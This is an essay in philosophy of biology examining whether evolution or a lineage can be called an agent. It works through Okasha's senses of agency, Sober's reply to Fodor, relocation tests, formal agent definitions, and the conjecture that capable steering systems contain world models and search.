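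This avoids the argument about predators and prey, but animals judged by the same standard don't necessarily share a goal. Each has its own inclusive fitness, just as each runner in a race has their own time. Dawkins describes a population of elephant seals in which 4 per cent of the males accounted for 88 per cent of the matings. The other males ate a large share of the food, so a lineage whose goal was to grow would produce far fewer males. Yet about half of the animals born in such species are male.

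Fisher found the reason. Every pup has one father and one mother, so males as a group have exactly as many offspring as females. If there were ten females for every male, an average son would have ten times as many offspring as an average daughter. Mothers who tended to bear sons would have more grandchildren, and the tendency would spread until the sexes were about equally common. Selection among the seals therefore maintains a proportion of males that is wasteful for the population.

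A species is no more unified than a population. A sexual species has a fairly clear boundary because its members mate mainly with each other, but its populations can evolve in opposite directions. Cave populations of the Mexican tetra have lost their sight, while river populations have kept it. If the species were the agent, it would be pursuing both outcomes at once.

Selection also makes it harder to treat a population as a single agent, because it occurs only when some variants increase their share of the population while the share of others shrinks. A lineage of identical clones would come closest to having one purpose, but selection could not act within it because its members don't differ.

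Selection could still act between such lineages, and the *Pseudomonas* experiment came close to this. The researchers started each new vial from a single colony, which usually descends from one cell, so they left behind most of the rivals that had arisen in the old vial. An animal that develops from one fertilised egg limits conflict among its cells in much the same way. A lineage that regularly passes through a single cell is therefore a better candidate for an agent than an ordinary population. But the researchers imposed this bottleneck, and most populations have nothing like it.

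### Moving the candidate

To ask whether an entity has unity of purpose, we must first pick out the entity. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026), Bourrat and Barron propose a way to do this. They count something as a candidate for having goals if it can keep itself in existence and reproduce, at least for a time. To judge this, they imagine isolating it and placing it at a random spot in its biologically normal environment, meaning the things and conditions it routinely interacts with. It is a candidate if it needs only the resources available there. If it has to be put back in a particular place in a larger system to last and reproduce, any goal belongs to that system.

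They go through the levels of biological organisation from genes upwards. Their most surprising case is the retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that can copy itself through RNA and insert the copy elsewhere in the genome. Autonomous retrotransposons carry the genes for the proteins that do this, while others depend on proteins from the autonomous ones.

| Entity | Where it lands | What happens | Candidate? |
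|---|---|---|---|
| Human gene | Cell nucleus | The cell copies it only if it rejoins the DNA in a suitable position | No |
| Human chromosome | Cell nucleus | It contains sites where copying can start, but outside the nucleus copying is impossible | Only within the nucleus |
| Autonomous retrotransposon | Cell | It can persist and make copies of itself | Yes |
| Non-autonomous retrotransposon | Cell | It can do the same if the necessary proteins are present | Depends on the cell |
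| Cell | Body | Many cells survive and some divide, but long motor neurons soon die | Often |
| Tissue or organ | Body | It usually dies unless surgeons connect it properly | Rarely |
| Organism | Habitat | It can usually survive and reproduce for a time | Usually |
| Social insect colony | Habitat | It continues to grow and reproduce, as beehives do when beekeepers move them | Often |

The results depend on the choice of environment, which Bourrat and Barron admit is partly arbitrary. They argue, for example, that laboratory-grown meat doesn't show that a tissue can live on its own, because its environment is the laboratory and it would die if somebody put it down just anywhere in the room.

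They also made the test easy to pass on purpose. Passing it makes something a candidate, and they leave open whether it really represents a goal. They consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, and they don't think any candidate's behaviour is beyond what physics and chemistry can explain.

The test and Okasha's condition can give different results. A mitochondrial gene for male sterility presumably fails the test, as other genes do, but Okasha lets us treat sterility as that gene's goal. Bourrat and Barron would allow this as shorthand, just as they allow us to describe a heart as being for pumping blood, which is useful even though a heart on its own is a poor candidate for having goals. They object only to taking the shorthand literally and attributing to a part what belongs only to the whole.

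They don't apply the test to populations or to natural selection, but we can extend it. The beavers of Tierra del Fuego went through something harsher than the test, because people moved them to another continent rather than to another part of their usual habitat. The population survived and spread across the archipelago. But a population may pass the test only because its members do. A mere collection of beavers would also have survived and spread, because each beaver can feed itself and needs only a mate to reproduce. A honeybee colony is different, since a handful of workers cannot keep one going without a queen.

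A lineage also includes its ancestors, the generations that Flint wanted to treat as the controller, and nobody can move those. Nearly all of the beavers' ancestors were dead by 1946, and the only part of them that reached Tierra del Fuego was what they had passed on to their descendants.

With natural selection, it is hard to say what we would move. If somebody transferred the drug-resistant viruses from the treated macaque to an untreated one, the viruses could multiply there, but the selection for resistance would not move with them, because it depends on the drug. Some processes can be moved, such as a flame that keeps burning when it is carried to fresh wood. But selection consists in how variants fare in particular surroundings, so a population that moves will come under different selection. It would therefore be misleading to say that selection fails the test, because there is no separate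 thing to test. All life on earth, taken together, is a thing, but it has no larger normal environment within which we could move it.

### Where would the boundary go?

The commenter who called evolution an optimiser but not an agent had a similar worry, that evolution is so spread out and has no clear boundary. A person who solves the same problem in one brain is much easier to tell apart from their environment. The commenter also thought that we can call something a controller only if we can point to its observations and actions, as well as the outcome.

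Being spread out doesn't by itself disqualify evolution as an agent, since an ant colony consists of many separate bodies and still passes the relocation test. *Mind Everywhere* (2026) defends the unusually liberal view that cells, organisms and social groups can all be agents, to the extent that their parts are integrated well enough to achieve goals on a different scale from the parts' own. Even on that view, a population whose members mostly compete would be a weak candidate for agency.

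The lack of a boundary is a more serious problem. Cheetahs and gazelles are each part of the environment that selects among the other. If the agent includes only the gazelles, much of what determines which of them survive lies outside it. If it includes both species, each is part of the agent and also part of the other's environment, and the same reasoning would bring in the grass, the parasites and everything else that evolves alongside them. The problem arises even within one species when fitness is frequency-dependent, because every variant is then part of its rivals' environment.

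A population's sensing is also hard to separate from its actions. A thermostat measures the temperature and then switches the heating on. When a cheetah kills a slow gazelle, the population seems to receive information that slowness is dangerous, but the same death also makes the population faster on average, with no step in between that could count as a response. The individual gazelle does have separate observations and actions, since it sees the cheetah and then runs.

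### Do organisms direct evolution?

The physiologists Raymond and Denis Noble instead treat organisms as the agents. In *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (2017), they agree that evolution has no foresight or long-term goal, but argue that organisms and their populations partly direct it. They deny that genes are agents, because a gene affects the body only through networks of interactions in the cell. Navarro Prieto, in *Denis Noble's Philosophy of Biology*, calls this position "active Darwinism", as opposed to a passive kind in which organisms only appear to be agents.

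Their best example is the immune system. When an infection arrives, certain immune cells begin to mutate the variable part of their antibody genes about a million times as fast as normal, while the rest of the genome stays largely unchanged. Cells whose antibodies fit the pathogen multiply, and the others die. The individual mutations are random, but the body controls when and where they occur. We can identify the agent (the animal), what it senses (the infection) and what it does. The process also uses variation and selection to serve a goal. But the selection is among cells inside one body, and the animal's offspring don't inherit most of the result.

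Noble and Noble's example of changes that do pass to later generations is bacteria with easily mutated sites, like the one that evolved in *Pseudomonas*. Seven such sites with two states each could produce 128 different types. Noble and Noble compare this to the immune system and speak of goals within populations. The comparison is weak, because these sites mutate at random times, whether or not the environment has changed. Noble and Noble themselves say that a goal-directed system needs feedback from the environment, and here the feedback comes from selection. Their better example is cells that control changes to part of their DNA through signalling pathways that sense nutrients.

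Organisms also affect evolution by choosing mates, as Darwin recognised, and by choosing where to live. It is doubtful that this amounts to directing evolution, because directing usually means aiming at the result. If females prefer males with long tails, tails may grow longer over many generations, but each female is only choosing a mate. Noble and Noble's examples mostly show organisms pursuing their own goals, with evolutionary change as a side effect.

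DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, go further and reject the idea that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. They call this idea theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Their criticism applies only partly to Noble and Noble, who accept that mutation and selection produced the abilities they describe. Noble and Noble argue that those abilities then changed how evolution works. This is plausible and doesn't depend on calling organisms agents.

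Even if organisms direct evolution, it doesn't follow that evolution is an agent. Drivers choosing their own routes can together cause a traffic jam, but that doesn't make the traffic as a whole an agent.

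## Does calling evolution an agent stretch the word too far?

Whether it is a mistake to call evolution an agent depends on which of the word's established meanings is used. In the Big Biology podcast episode *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Samir Okasha distinguishes four. A minimal agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. For example, a rat does something when it moves its paw to press a lever, but not when an experimenter moves the paw for it. An intelligent agent, as AI researchers use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response, so even a thermostat can be one. A rational agent, in economics, makes consistent choices, so if it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. An intentional agent deliberates and acts to reach a goal that it represents in its mind. Okasha thinks that the vast majority of organisms, including all invertebrates,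 are not intentional agents.

Biologists use the language of intentions for them anyway. They also use it for animals whose minds are open to debate, for example when they say a mother rat kills her injured young because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Okasha calls this type 1 agential thinking. It treats the evolutionary reason for a behaviour as the goal of something that evolved, usually an organism but sometimes a gene or a group. He thinks it can be useful as a metaphor if the thing has enough unity of purpose. Type 2 agential thinking treats natural selection itself as the agent, and Okasha thinks biologists should generally avoid it.

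### Mother Nature

Darwin was the first to write this way. He described natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the world, keeping the good and eliminating the bad, and added that these were only metaphors. Okasha thinks Darwin was too relaxed about them. Many early readers failed to understand that selection has no foresight, and describing it as a careful inspector makes this harder to grasp.

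Okasha also complains that the metaphor makes the simplest kind of selection look typical. When fitnesses stay fixed, the best variant takes over and mean fitness rises to its maximum, as a sensible Mother Nature would arrange. But the conditions this requires almost never hold in the real world, and a reader who pictured Mother Nature making choices would be surprised by what happens to the doomed population of co-operators and defectors.

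Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, stresses that this objection concerns the mistakes the description encourages and has little to do with whether selection really has beliefs and desires. A careful writer could therefore try to avoid those mistakes by adding that this agent is short-sighted and keeps changing its preferences. Okasha accepts that people who know the science aren't misled, but worries about the much larger number who know a little of it. Teachers could test whether the metaphor misleads such people by explaining selection to some students with it and to others without it.

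### Darwinian paranoia

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also distrusts type 1 thinking. His 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* warns against "Darwinian paranoia", the tendency to explain every evolutionary outcome by reasons, plots and strategies. He took the phrase from Richard Francis. According to Godfrey-Smith, once people have seen a hidden agenda explain one thing, they become reluctant to accept explanations without one. If the agenda turns out to be wrong, they look for another instead of asking whether there was one at all.

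Veit gives some psychological evidence for this. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a square, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano uses ventriloquism in his talks with an orangutan puppet called Kevin, and his audiences can't help feeling that Kevin is conscious even though they know he isn't. If people see minds in triangles and puppets, then evolution looking purposeful to them is weak evidence that it has purposes. It isn't evidence against purposes either, since people also see minds in other people, who do have them.

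Daniel Dennett reviewed the book in 2011 and admired it, but complained that he had expected many bad examples and found none. He thought the pull Godfrey-Smith described was simply the power of the intentional stance. We take this stance when we treat something as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Godfrey-Smith had also objected that talk of agents in evolution mixes the literal with the metaphorical, but Dennett called this "a feature, not a bug", because he saw no sharp line between real beliefs and as-if ones. In his view, a thermostat and an adult human differ in complexity, and the intentional stance can be useful for both.

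Veit tries to supply the missing examples. One comes from the mat-forming *Pseudomonas*. Some cells live in a mat without helping to hold it together, and biologists call them "cheats" because they multiply until the mat collapses. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that these cells might also save the mats, because they can leave and start new ones. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found that groups whose life cycle used cheats became fitter than groups under a regime that purged them. Veit argues that the word "cheat" had made the idea harder to think of. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends "producers" and "non-producers" instead.

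This is modest evidence, because Rainey and Kerr did think of the idea, and nobody can say how much sooner it would have come without the word "cheat". The trouble may also lie in the moral judgement that the word carries. Someone who treated the cells as agents and asked what a cell could gain by leaving a doomed mat might have reached the same hypothesis quickly.

Bourrat and Barron give another example, the old belief that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring. This belief hid the fact that the workers collectively control her. The corrected account still describes the bees as agents, but with different goals. Godfrey-Smith could see this as one agenda replacing another, while Dennett could say that people used the intentional stance to correct a mistake they had made with it.

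### Reasons that nobody has in mind

Dennett's defence extends to selection itself. He often wrote about Mother Nature as an agent, and described the living world as "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons". A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick then gets all the food, but the chick presumably doesn't know that. On Dennett's view, the reason existed before anyone represented it.

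This view is appealing because biologists do discover such reasons, and can be wrong about them. But the cuckoo's reason is just that, in the past, chicks that pushed the eggs out got more food than chicks that didn't, and so left more descendants. If we call this selection's reason, then an agent needs only a history of selection to have reasons. Even a reason in this sense requires a fact about which effect of the behaviour mattered, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection can't supply one.

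Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Yiddish for "grandmother's tale"), quotes Fodor's argument and replies to it. An example Sober had used years earlier helps explain the dispute. A toy sorts marbles by letting them fall through round holes. In one batch, all the round marbles are red and none of the square ones are, so only red marbles get through. The toy selects for roundness, not for redness, even though the round marbles and the red marbles are the same marbles.

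Statements about what people want behave in a similar way. Someone may want to meet a famous author but not their neighbour, without knowing that the author is their neighbour. Fodor asked what could make it true that selection favoured one trait and not another when the two always occur together. A mind could make it true by intending to select one of them, but Fodor held that no mind guides natural selection. Laws about which traits are fitter could also make it true, but he thought there were none. Being big isn't fitter than being small in general, for instance, and the world is full of both big and small creatures. He concluded that natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do.

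If Fodor were right, selection could have definite aims only if it were a mind. Sober answers that "selection for" is a statement about causes. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. The toy has no mind, yet it shows selection for round marbles as well as selection of red ones. Fodor accepted this about the toy because its mechanism can let only round things through. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature can't also determine what is selected for.

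He also thinks that biology has the laws Fodor was looking for, once somebody specifies the environment. Fisher's explanation of equal sex ratios is one. If a population mates at random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, there will be selection for producing equal numbers of each and against producing more daughters. Fodor compared being selected for to getting rich, which people do in so many ways that no theory could cover them all. Sober grants that cases of selection may have little in common, but replies that physics is in the same position. It has separate laws for how gravity and electricity arise, and a single law for how any force makes things move. Biology likewise has separate models of what makes particular traits fitter, and general rules for what happens to a trait once it is fitter.

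Sober's reply seems right. It also weakens one of Okasha's arguments against evolutionary goals, which is that the same behaviour fits many different goals. Selection against eyes and selection for better feeding structures could both make cave fish blind, but they are different causes. A lineage's evolution can therefore have a definite direction with a definite cause and still have no aim, just as the toy selects for roundness without trying to collect round marbles.

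### A word for minds

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne want to keep the word "agency" for cases where psychological explanations are useful, which means people and possibly other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates. They criticize biologists who attribute agency to all organisms, but if bacteria and trees don't qualify as agents, the case for natural selection is even weaker.

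DiFrisco and Gawne argue that explaining what something does by its goal is circular unless we can detect the goal without relying on what happens. We can ask people what they want, but we can't ask a stem cell that fails to specialise and dies whether that was its goal. Persistence and plasticity don't solve the problem, because animals head towards death from every starting point and after every disturbance, and it would be strange to call death their goal. They also reject the idea that because agency evolved gradually, even the simplest organisms must have a small amount of it. Flight evolved gradually too, but that doesn't mean the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

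In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), DiFrisco says that "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk to each other about intentions, beliefs, freedom and personhood. Sonia Sultan, one of the biologists DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, replies in the same article that her idea of agency is a testable hypothesis and involves neither conscious desire nor intention. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that it would take strong evidence to show that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, but complains that the critics have attacked a broad target.

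The criticism works better against evolution than against organisms. Suppose a bacterium swims towards food because its ancestors left more descendants when they did so. Selection explains the bacterium's apparent purpose without assuming any other purpose. If selection were an agent in the psychological sense, we would be explaining a small purpose by a larger one, which we would then have to explain.

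However, the criticism applies only to the psychological meaning of "agent". An economist can still call a company a rational agent, and an engineer can still call a thermostat an intelligent one. Okasha suspects that these looser meanings may add nothing. He tells Quanta Magazine that agency in biology often seems to be just "a fancy synonym" for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently to different conditions.

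### Formal tests

Some researchers have tried to define agents precisely enough to test whether something is one. In 2018 Orseau and colleagues proposed a version of the intentional stance based on compression, in which something is an agent if stating an objective lets us describe its behaviour more briefly. For example, a complete list of a chess player's career moves would be very long, but knowing that the player is trying to win makes most of them easier to predict, so we can record them in less space.

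Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, find two problems with this definition. If a system can only do one of two things, the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress. The definition also considers only what the system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so the definition may count the rock as an agent.

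Their own definition looks at what the system would do in other circumstances. An agent is a system that would change its policy, its rule for acting, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips in the wrong direction 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

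0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will go left. If instead the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, it should try to go left in order to end up on the right. A mouse that adjusts in these ways is going where it goes because of the cheese.

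A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. The finished system usually won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining would produce a different system. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the processes that create them.

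Kenton and colleagues don't apply their definition to evolution when setting it out, but somebody easily could. Natural selection created the bacterium. If a chemical that signals food came to signal poison, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, but the lineage would be likely to lose the attraction over many generations. Likewise, a lineage in the dark and a lineage in the light evolve different eyes because eyes have different effects in the two environments. This is the best formal case for calling a lineage an agent, since the definition requires neither a mind nor foresight.

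The definition can also help identify what the lineage's goal would be. Suppose that co-operators in the doomed population could keep all of the benefit they now share with everybody. Each would then leave 1.4 offspring, compared with 0.6 for a defector, and co-operation would spread. The population therefore does adapt to some changes in what co-operating does. Now suppose that everybody still shares the benefit, but it doubles in size. Defectors take over as before, because a defector still leaves 0.2 more offspring than a co-operator, even though co-operation is now worth twice as much to the population. The population responds to the difference between the two types' offspring and not to the effect on its own survival, so if this lineage is an agent, survival isn't its goal.

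The definition may be too broad, however. A river would dig a different channel if the rock on one side were softer, and one could argue that the channel is the river's policy. Whether a river or a lineage counts as an agent then depends on what we are willing to call a policy.

A bubble of steam in a boiling pot is a useful test for any definition of "agent", because it grows as it rises and somebody could describe it as trying to become as big as possible. The table compares the bubble with four other things. The first four rows use Okasha's meanings of "agent", and the last row uses a requirement from Hamidi and Deacon, discussed below. Some of the verdicts come from the people who proposed the definitions. Most come from applying a definition to a new case, including all the verdicts for the bubble and nearly all for the lineage.

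| What an agent must do | Steam bubble | Thermostat | Bacterium | Evolving lineage | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, instead of having things happen to it | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Sense its surroundings and respond | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Choose consistently | Makes no choices | Yes, trivially | Probably | Not always | Not always |
| Represent a goal in its mind | No | No | No | No | Yes |
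| Behave in a way that an objective describes more briefly | Perhaps | Hardly | Probably | In simple cases | Yes |
| Change its policy if its actions had different effects | No | Only with its designers | Mostly only with its lineage | Yes, over generations | Yes |
| Sustain and copy itself | No | No | Yes | Through its members | Yes |

Whether the lineage acts is doubtful, because evolutionary change consists largely of its members living, breeding and dying, and much of what decides this, such as drought or predators, lies outside the lineage. Its choices can also be inconsistent, which breaks the economists' rule. This happens when types beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, so that selection favours paper over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors. An objective describes the lineage's behaviour briefly when fitnesses are fixed, since "mean fitness rises" then covers most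 of what happens. It shortens the description much less when fitness depends on frequency, because we also need to know how each type fares against the others.

The lineage best fits the definition that also counts a thermostat along with its designers as an agent, and it least fits the one that requires a mind. So a person can call evolution an agent without misusing the word, provided they say which definition they are using and accept what else it covers. Problems arise when someone uses a loose definition to establish the claim and then draws conclusions that need a strict one, for example that a lineage will plan ahead or protect itself. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell would object to comparing definitions this way. He told Quanta Magazine that people tend to use them as all-or-nothing criteria, and he doesn't think agency is that kind of phenomenon. But even if agency comes in degrees,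 we need to say what is being measured, because the table shows that the order of the five depends on it.

### Does evolutionary theory define an agent?

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, respond to a complaint that reinforcement learning has precise definitions of an agent's environment but no agreed definition of the agent. They ask whether evolutionary theory could supply one. They think evolutionary ideas can also help with other problems in the field, such as how a learner can pursue several objectives at once. They point out that organisms can fly, see and hear although selection applied only one criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce.

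Hamidi and Deacon don't think that evolutionary theory can define an agent. Selection requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, and the theory doesn't explain how such things work. Saying that DNA carries information doesn't help, because something has to read the DNA. They want to start instead with the simplest living process, one that uses energy and materials to hold off the physical decay that would otherwise occur. They consider this necessary for a theory of agency but not enough to explain human agency.

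This is a good argument against using evolutionary theory as a definition, but it doesn't settle whether a lineage is an agent. Economics doesn't explain how shopkeepers digest food, yet a shop may still be an agent in the economic sense. Hamidi and Deacon also consider the more direct claim that evolution has goals. They find it tempting because evolution seems to have a direction and explains where an organism's rewards come from, but they reject it on the ground that almost everyone agrees evolution has no purposes. Daniel McShea disputes something close to this in his account of goal-directed trends, but his account stops short of agency, so it would only partly support the view that evolution is an agent.

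### What does the label predict?

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner says he thinks much of this discussion overlooks what scientists use the idea of an agent for. He points out that all models contain things that don't exist. For example, biologists who study cycles in rabbit populations often treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, with an imaginary part, because it makes the mathematics easier. Treating an organism as an agent is no worse if it leads to testable predictions. Gardner adds that we can't ask for the best value of a trait without assuming an agent whose goal the trait serves, and that people find many logical problems much easier when the problems involve agents with goals.

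One success, which Gardner discusses, is David Haig's theory of the conflict between a fetus's maternal and paternal genes. Population genetics can describe the same process, but someone thinking only about gene frequencies might never have asked what each gene stood to gain. Gardner argues that the agent must be the physical piece of DNA in a particular fetus, because the same variant comes from the mother in some bodies and from the father in others.

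This is a success for type 1 thinking, as are Gardner's other examples. He reads Fisher's theorem as showing that the individual organism is the agent and its goal is to maximise its own fitness, or its inclusive fitness if it interacts with relatives. Groups can be agents when there is little or no selection within them. Even if we accept all this, it gives us no reason to treat selection as an agent too.

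Treating a whole species as something with a goal has tended to mislead people. In the 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards claimed that animals behave in certain ways for the good of their group or species, and Bourrat and Barron use his claim as a warning about explanations that appeal to goals. If a species were an agent trying to survive, we would expect its members to have fewer young when food was short, to leave enough for the rest. Wynne-Edwards's critics objected that this overlooks what happens to individuals. If animals that hold back leave fewer descendants than animals that don't, holding back will disappear, however much it would have helped the species. Animals may still have fewer young when food is short, but this could be because a parent raises more of them to adulthood by not attempting too many.

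A case in which the agent description seems to work well is drug resistance, where doctors can think of a virus as an opponent looking for a way out. Suppose that an infection consists of 150,000 viruses with a new generation every day. A single mutation makes a virus resistant to drug A and a different one makes it resistant to drug B. Each occurs once in 100,000 copies and lowers fitness by 10 per cent when no drug is present. Before treatment, new mutations balance those that selection removes when each kind has about

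150,000 × 0.00001 / 0.1 = 15

carriers. If the doctor gives drug A alone, the 15 viruses that resist it will take over. An opponent looking for a way out would have found one, and population genetics makes the same prediction.

Suppose the doctor gives both drugs at once, and either alone can stop a virus without the matching mutation. Viruses with both mutations arise mainly from the 30 or so that have one, at a rate of 30 × 0.00001 = 0.0003 a day, or about once in nine years. They also leave fewer descendants than other viruses before treatment, so there will almost certainly be none when it starts, and the infection should die out. An opponent that could plan, and knew both drugs were coming, could be ready for them within weeks. It would let the viruses that resist drug A fill the whole population, and the second mutation would then arise more than once a day.

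Someone who defends calling evolution an agent can answer that the virus is an opponent that doesn't know about the drugs and can't plan for them. This description gives the right prediction, but only because we have used population genetics to decide what the opponent can't do.

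## Does evolution show that agent-like behaviour needs no agent-like structure?

A lineage of viruses can evolve resistance to a drug even though nothing in the lineage predicts what the drug will do. Natural selection is therefore a possible counterexample to the conjecture that started the discussion. The conjecture is that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. In the version Wentworth discusses, the probability approaches 1 as systems become larger or better at steering.

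People who agree on all the biology could still reach four conclusions. Evolution might have agent-like structure. It might lack that structure and count against the conjecture. It might not steer robustly enough for the conjecture to apply. Or, as Jermyn suspected, world models and planning might be the wrong concepts for describing it.

### Structure in a system's history

Evolution matters even more to a longer version of the conjecture, which Garrabrant gave in 2019. A robot could behave exactly like a skilled agent by following an enormous table that lists the right action for every possible series of observations, though the table contains no model and no search. Garrabrant didn't count this as a direct counterexample, because finding that table among all the useless ones might take something with agent-like structure. A program that printed every possible table wouldn't be a counterexample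 either, since somebody would still have to pick out the good one. The longer version therefore allows the structure to be in the program that behaves like an agent, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

An ant colony is a harder case. In Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*, Deborah Gordon describes 30 years of work on harvester ants in the south-western United States. When one ant touches another with its antennae, it learns only that it has met an ant with a particular odour, and it responds to how often this happens. Gordon's team put glass beads into nests, each with the odour of ants that do a particular task, and could alter a colony's behaviour by changing how often the ants met the beads. Colonies use such meetings to regulate their foraging, and Gordon thinks this process evolved because colonies needed to save water.

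The colony responds sensibly to its circumstances, though apparently no ant has a picture of what the colony needs. If the colony has no model or planner of its own, the longer version requires one in its history, which is evolution. Pointing out that colonies learn a little, and so have some structure of their own, doesn't remove the problem, because a bacterium climbing a food gradient raises it again with fewer parts. The biologists who noticed the ants don't supply the missing structure either. Nobody had to pick this colony out of a heap of useless ones, as someone did with the printed tables, and the ants would forage just as well unobserved.

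The longer version therefore depends on whether natural selection has agent-like structure. If it does, no organism, nor anything an organism makes, can be a counterexample, because they all have selection in their history. The conjecture would then be true of nearly everything we might test it on, but we couldn't use it to learn what is inside an ant colony or a computer program. If natural selection lacks the structure, the colony and the bacterium are counterexamples, unless someone finds the structure inside them or denies that they behave like agents.

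### What a predictor adds

In Flint's example, a computer sends out simple robots and copies the most successful. Some invented numbers show what changes when the computer gets a predictor. Suppose first that it has no predictor and is looking for ore, which is at one of 1,000 places. Each day it sends its 100 robots to 100 different places chosen at random, so it has a 10 per cent chance of finding the ore each day and takes ten days on average. It then copies the successful robot's routine to the others, and the whole fleet collects ore.

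In the faster version, the robots also film what they pass. If each robot passes ten places and no two routes overlap, the computer has film of all 1,000 places by the first evening. It trains a predictor on the film, uses the predictor to estimate what each routine would bring back, and sends the whole fleet to the ore on the second day.

Speed alone doesn't prove that the second computer has a model, since the first might just have been unlucky. A better test is to change the goal. Suppose the owner now wants timber, which is at a different place. The computer with the predictor can reuse its film and have timber the next day. The other computer has recorded only how much ore each robot collected, so it has to start again and needs another ten days on average. (A predictor that had learned to predict only amounts of ore would be no help either.)

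Natural selection is like the slower computer in this respect. The desert plants, for example, couldn't reuse the probability of rain when the rewards changed. But the slower computer is a poor counterexample to the longer version of the conjecture, because engineers who could model and plan built it. Natural selection is a much better counterexample, because it does the same kind of work without engineers.

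### Merging the model with the plan

We can't stop there, because Flint's other program was meant to show that a planner need not keep its model in a separate place. That program samples possible models and adjusts a plan to suit each one. The argument applies to agents that build their models and plans by gradual improvement.

Suppose a ferry's computer has to decide how far upstream to aim so that the current carries the boat to the dock. The best choice is 10 metres if the current is weak and 50 if it is strong. The evidence fits a strong current three times as well as a weak one, and the penalty for missing the dock grows with the square of the distance. A computer with a separate model would give the weak current a probability of 25 per cent and the strong one 75, then calculate that it should aim 40 metres upstream.

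The merged program starts with any plan, say zero metres. It repeatedly samples one of the two currents and moves the plan a little towards the best choice for that current, taking steps three times as large for the strong current because the strong current fits the evidence better. At 40 metres, the downward steps for the weak current (1 × 30) and the upward steps for the strong one (3 × 10) cancel out, so the plan settles there. The program reaches the same answer without storing the probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent.

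Flint concluded that the best agents can't all have separate parts, because for every agent that does, there is one with merged parts that eventually reaches the same plan. This is a good objection to the view that every agent contains a separate model. But the conjecture is about what is probable, and agents with merged parts might be rare among systems that steer well, especially as they generally need more computation.

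The argument also applies less well to evolution than it seems to. The merged program never stores an overall view of the current, but it still plans, because at every step it uses some model to work out where the boat would land, all before the ferry leaves. Natural selection, by contrast, would be like sending out hundreds of ferries with different settings and copying those that reached the dock.

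Someone could reply that each generation meets a real environment instead of a sampled model, and that this shifts the gene pool slightly, just as each sample shifts the ferry's plan. This reply fits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, which *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) quotes and disputes. But if the world counts as the model, then anything that responds to its surroundings has one, including a thermostat.

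### Do capable agents have to contain models?

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-stage goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how likely a robot is to get up a slippery ramp on each attempt. We give it a goal that it can meet either by turning left and then succeeding on at most 30 of its next 100 attempts, or by turning right and then succeeding on more than 30. If more than 30 successes are likely, a competent robot will turn right. We repeat this with other numbers in place of 30, and the number at which the robot switches sides gives us an estimate of its chance of success.

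Let P be the true probability of some result, n the largest number of stages in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the estimate is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent achieves goals with up to 101 stages at 90 per cent of the best possible rate, we can estimate a probability whose true value is one half to within about 7 percentage points. We can do the same with an agent that achieves goals with up to 1,001 stages at only 10 per cent of the best possible rate.

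The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. These assumptions fit evolution badly, because a variant's prospects change as its rivals become more or less common. The mismatch would matter less if the result held approximately under less ideal conditions. Richens and colleagues did find that their method still worked well in a simulated environment with 20 states when the agents failed completely at some goals.

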